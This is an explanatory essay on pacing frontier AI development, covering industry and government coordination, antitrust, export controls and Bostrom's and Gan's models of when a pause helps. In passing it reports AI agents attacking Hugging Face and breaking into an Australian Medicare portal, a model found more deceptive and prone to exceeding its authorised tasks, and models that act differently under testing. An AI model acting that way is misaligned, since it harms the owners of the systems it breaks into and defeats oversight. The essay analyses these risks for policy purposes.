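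Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

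His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
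3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and its evaluators had begun work by November. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments, but the first would make them easier by exposing hidden racing sooner.

Musk responded to the essay with "Dario is right", and Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. Neither statement was a commitment. If the race is a stag hunt, they still help because they build trust. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, they help little, because a leader who meant to keep racing would also want his rivals to believe he was about to slow down.

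### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and should keep them from breaking into other systems. A separate internal team and an outside auditor should each test whether these controls work, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

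The accord covers most of the leading American developers, including some that had shown less interest in outside checks than Anthropic. It responds directly to the failures of the summer. But it sets no minimum level of safety for models and no limit on how fast companies may improve them, so a company could pass every audit and still race its competitors. It also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

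*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies that signed the accord for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord does mention that laws might follow. On the day of the signing, OpenAI also announced products meant to make its AI more persistent, capable and independent, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's interest in slowing down.

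### The hotline between Washington and Beijing

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington that same month, the US and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the resulting working groups.

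If, for example, an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, a quick warning through such a channel might keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack by the US government. The warning would work only if Beijing believed it, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert.

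US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't mention this. Neither government has promised to slow down, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

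The next round of talks was due in November. Gilad Abiri wrote about the dialogue in Caixin on the 24th and still had no results to discuss, although Trump and Xi were due to have met again in Shenzhen by then. His article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

The Cold War gives some reason for patience. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. Less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but they didn't limit their numbers of long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline can therefore be a first step towards real restraint, but if restraint on AI also took nine years, it would probably come too late.

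### Companies that held back on their own

The clearest changes in behaviour have come from companies acting alone. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The decision shows that internal tests can stop a release even under heavy competition, but outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was or how much safer the later model is.

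On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in capabilities research. It is continuing smaller-scale research.

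No particular incident prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of foresight than a recall after an accident would be. Anthropic had the top-ranked public model in November, and Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that a leader may slow down first, though not for long if its rivals keep racing. Amodei thinks a responsible company influences others most when it is ahead, but he acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

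### Money, competition law and export controls

The companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks shareholders might make it harder to be cautious.

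Competition law is another obstacle to slowing down together. Six days after Amodei published his plan, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American law generally lets competitors delay their products if each decides independently. If they agree on the delay, customers can argue that the agreement deprived them of better products. Acting for the sake of safety may not protect the companies, because in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, supposedly to protect public safety.

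Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety tests and incident reports, since they could still compete on everything else. An agreement between companies to limit their speed is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Congress could avoid this problem by setting the limit itself, because companies could then follow it without making an agreement with one another.

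Export controls make agreement between the United States and China harder. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one aim is to prevent misuse, though technology already public would be exempt.

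Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety. A larger American lead would give American companies more time to be careful. But China has little reason to accept a joint slowdown that would leave it permanently behind, so the United States might have to offer something in return, such as more chips for data centres that inspectors could visit.

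Companies have also been slow to tell governments what went wrong. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but Australia's government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such delays would also weaken the hotline, because the US government can't warn China's government about an incident that a company has not disclosed. California's reporting rule might not help, since it mainly covers incidents that cause death or injury or involve a risk of catastrophe.

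### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, thinks companies should not set their own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei is probably sincere in his concern but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals if they get in its way.

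Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can fine a bank that breaks the rules. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic or its investors did, the evaluators would depend on the people they were meant to check. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

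Karpf also says Amodei tells the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. That isn't quite fair, because Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and to have the power to block dangerous models. His November 2026 essay also calls for laws on risk assessment, testing and the speed of AI progress. But Karpf's criticism applies to the current arrangement, since Anthropic invited its evaluators and no law stops it from sending them away. The redactions in METR's October assessment show that Anthropic can also withhold much of the evaluators' findings from the public.

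Karpf also complains that Anthropic favours rules that would give it an advantage, such as making its rivals adopt tests it already performs. Safety rules can protect large companies from competition, because a $20 million test would be trivial for a company worth $2 trillion but could ruin a start-up. Amodei's proposed tests would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies, though not one trying to catch up with the leaders. A rule can serve both a company and the public, as the Montreal Protocol did when it created a market for DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. The best safeguard is for legislators to write the rules with advice from people who don't stand to profit from them.

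Other critics think all these steps are too small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Defenders can answer that a first agreement is useful if it builds the means for a stronger one. Evaluators who learn to verify a six-week delay could later verify a longer one, and auditors could one day enforce a legal standard. This is plausible, but governments have held climate talks for decades without going much further than their first agreements.

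### What this record supports so far

People have reacted to AI much faster than they did to climate change. The White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and two leading companies have since given up or delayed something valuable. This supports the fourth premise, at least for dangers that first appear as a survivable accident. But no government or group of companies has yet accepted an enforceable limit on the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks good governance is 90% likely has to count on laws and treaties that don't exist yet. The next year should provide better evidence.

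| | Success by the end of 2027 | Failure by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Accord** | All six companies hire outside auditors and publish the problems they find | The audits stay secret or never happen |
| **Legislation** | Congress requires independent tests and lets officials block a release | Testing remains voluntary |
| **Hotline** | Both governments define an incident and send prompt warnings | One of them learns of a serious incident from the news |
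| **Incident reports** | Companies inform affected governments within days | Governments still wait months |
| **Pacing** | Rivals match Anthropic's restraint, and outsiders confirm it | Anthropic abandons its limits once a rival overtakes it |

Pacing is the hardest of these tests, because companies have to give up a possible lead while their rivals are close behind. A year without a serious accident would not be enough to pass it, since companies could race and get lucky.

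## Whether slowing down improves the balance

AI companies have only just begun to slow down, and people disagree about whether they should slow down much further or not at all. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Amodei favours pacing development and thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom leans towards moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. Others oppose any slowdown because earlier cures would save lives or because a rival country might take the lead.

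### What a year's delay costs

Each year 62 million people die, about 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many existing lives, in expectation, as would be lost during the delay.

The real break-even cut in risk is probably lower. People who die during the delay would have benefited only from a successful launch, so at a starting risk of 20% the break-even cut is 0.6 percentage points. AI would also not prevent every death. Unless it reversed ageing, many of the people it saved would be old and would gain fewer years than the average person would lose through extinction. If each person saved gained 10 years, and each person would lose 40 through extinction, a cut of about 0.2 points would be enough. Slow clinical trials matter less than they seem to,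 because a year's delay in launching AI also delays every later cure by a year. But they do give ordinary medicine more time to find some of the same cures first.

For someone who mainly cares whether humanity survives, the break-even figure is even lower. Ord's estimates imply about a 7% risk of extinction this century from dangers other than AI, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Even if superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by more than 0.07 points.

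In Bostrom's timing models, about 200 million people die during a one-year delay, more than three times the actual number of deaths in a year. This is because everyone in the models has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, and so has 40 years left on average. Real people also have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die towards the end of that time and few will die next year.

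### Bostrom's timing models

In the simplest of these models, a launch carries a risk *p* of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by the same proportion each year. Bostrom looks for the wait that gives people alive today the most years of life:

best wait = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ is the 2.5% death rate before launch, and *m*₁ is the 0.07% death rate after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table shows some results.

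| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years |
| 5% | Launch at once | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because people keep dying while the risk barely falls. Very fast progress also does, because the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes.

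These results depend heavily on the inflated death rate. With a rate of 0.75% instead of 2.5%, the 8-month wait becomes about 11 years, or somewhat less if we account for the ageing of today's population. Discounting future years by 3% also lengthens the 8-month wait, to 2.6 years. Bostrom finds that a better quality of life after launch usually shortens the wait, while giving less value to each extra year of life lengthens it.

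In Bostrom's fuller models, the pace of safety research changes over time. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system exists, but then they can examine the system itself, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. Under many of his settings, the best pause begins when the system is ready and lasts months or a few years. In some cases, people alive today would gain from speeding up before that point, because the period of fast safety progress would start sooner.

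This advice assumes that developers can study a very capable system safely before they deploy it. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from an unreleased model, and a stronger one might do great harm during the pause. Bostrom also expects that AI just short of superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons, and this danger is a reason to keep the pause short. But if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry no more risk of death than a wait of less than 10 years does now.

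Another version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows how risky the system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80% risk would pass three in a row less than 1% of the time, so three passes would nearly rule out a risk that high. But a system with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time, so three passes would barely distinguish the two. The best strategy for developers is to launch after enough passes and keep working after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. For the tests to help, developers have to act on the results, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the system has to behave the same way in tests as it does in use, which current models don't always do.

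### When a pause helps most

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) allows for danger before deployment. In his model, running an AI system carries some danger every month, and each advance to a stronger system adds more. A pause stops the danger from new advances but not from the system already running. Safety research reduces both, and what researchers learn from one system also makes later ones safer.

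Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Computing power doubles every six months in the model. Companies spend half of it on making AI more capable and 5% on safety, and a month of safety research at that level removes 8.3% of all later danger.

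A 12-month pause at the start of this period, with the computing power for capabilities research moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. An early pause works best because three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. From about month 17, the same pause would add more danger than it removed, since the system already running would be very dangerous and there would be little development left to make safer.

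Gan's early pause begins only once AI can automate software engineering, which is already late by today's standards, so it conflicts less with Bostrom's case for a late pause than it seems to. The remaining disagreement is about whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. If half of those lessons became useless by the end of the period, and safety research became three times as productive, the best pause would start in month 9 and leave a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

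However, the large benefit of pausing is mostly an assumption. Gan takes the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the productivity of safety research to match the group's judgement that strict risk limits would lower the risk to about 40%. If the starting risk were 5% and safety research were a tenth as productive, his formula implies that the 12-month pause would lower the risk only to about 4%. This reduction of about one point is still more than the 0.75 points needed to offset the existing lives lost to the delay, but less than would be needed with Bostrom's death rate. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful. In Gan's example, a limit on capabilities research that extended the 18 months to 30 would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous systems.

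Gan also asks whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a fixed ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. With a ceiling of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, it could keep both promises only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as he assumes. At 69%, companies could meet both limits by doing only safety research for a year, then developing AI at the original pace while spending all their spare computing power on safety. This would leave an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the services' value over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a government would have to make these promises without knowing whether it could keep them.

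### How long a mutual pause can last

A country that pauses alone will eventually lose its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival six months behind needs 12 months to overtake a leader that halts. The rival takes longer than six months because at first about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

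If both countries pause and continue safety research, they can wait longer. In the example, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7%. But these figures assume that all danger ends once either country finishes the dangerous period safely. If the rival's AI stays dangerous until the rival finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

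A mutual pause also becomes harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that breaks the agreement later can catch up faster. A secret project by the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two. The other country has less time to detect the breach and respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter it. Eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. The table shows when this happens in Gan's examples.

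| Example | How long both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both do the same amount of safety research and can verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | They would never start |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 months |
| The countries are equally advanced and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 months |
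| The countries are equally advanced and a 6-month lead is decisive | They would never start |

These dates are only illustrations, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring and the value each country places on winning without data to estimate them. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, so countries could fail to pause even when both would gain from pausing. At the start of the main example, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

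The dates are less certain than the underlying problem, which is that a secret project gets faster as the stock of chips grows. The AI Futures Project's proposal includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, longer than any in the table. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would help such a pause last. Governments might be able to stop that growth because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Better algorithms would still let a secret project do more with the chips it had.

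### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early, and people who found it pointless might refuse another when it mattered. If governments ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed, later warnings would be less credible. Development might move underground, to less cooperative countries, or into military programmes exempt from the rules. Talk of a pause could make governments see AI as more strategically important and compete harder. Parties to a treaty might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. During a pause, people would remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, before society had any practice with the systems in between.

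The other dangers are mostly political. Companies might fill in forms instead of doing useful safety work, and a recession might make people more hostile to one another. Some campaigners could turn violent, while AI companies might unite in self-defense and sideline safety researchers. The authority needed to enforce a pause could become oppressive, and a temporary pause could become permanent.

Critics reply that many of these describe a failed pause and so are reasons to design a better one. They also think the worry about pausing too early applied more to 2023 than to 2026, and that industry is already pushing back against safety rules. These are fair points, but no pause is certain to work. Suppose a successful pause would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, while a failed one would raise it to 12%. Leaving aside the downsides of delay, the attempt would be worthwhile if it had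 more than about a 29% chance of success.

The chance of harm also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to use some of its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, which limits how long it can wait. A government moratorium could last longer but might push AI into military hands. A worldwide ban with good verification could prevent that, but it would be more likely to become permanent because development couldn't continue anywhere else. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

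### Whether faster growth could be safer

Some economists argue that moving faster could reduce the total danger. According to Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in 2020 that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technology that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while but bring humanity through this period sooner.

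Suppose the period would last 50 years at the present rate of growth, with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% in total. Doubling the rate of growth would cut the period to 25 years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the total would fall to 4.9%. But if each advance in technology carried a fixed risk, the yearly risk would double and the total would stay at 9.5%. If haste made each advance more dangerous, so that the yearly risk tripled, the total would rise to 14%.

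Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper that Gan draws on. Faster progress reduces danger that builds up over time, but not danger that comes from progress itself. Speed is therefore a good defence against a long nuclear stand-off, for example, if the new technology would end it. It is a much weaker defence against misaligned superintelligence, because most of that danger comes from the advance itself and safety research needs time.

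The argument also assumes that richer societies will spend more on protection. A government that ignores most of the people who would benefit may still spend too little, and companies in a race may use their extra money to go faster. So faster growth is more likely to make the world safer if countries can already coordinate.

### How much time the first steps buy

The slowdowns companies have adopted so far are very short. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

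Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research could matter more. Lifland estimates that if the wait continued throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. If this longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These forecasts are very uncertain.

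Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI companies to a driver going 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but now thinks 85 is closer. Häggström wants the driver to stop.

However, a short delay also does comparatively little harm. Even if AI would end all deaths at once, about 425,000 people would die during a delay of two and a half days. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.005 percentage points would offset those deaths. Lifland also values the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

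His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead. Amodei hopes a year or two would remove much of the risk. Even a delay that short could be hard to get without China's cooperation, because in Gan's example the rival overtakes a halted leader after 12 months.
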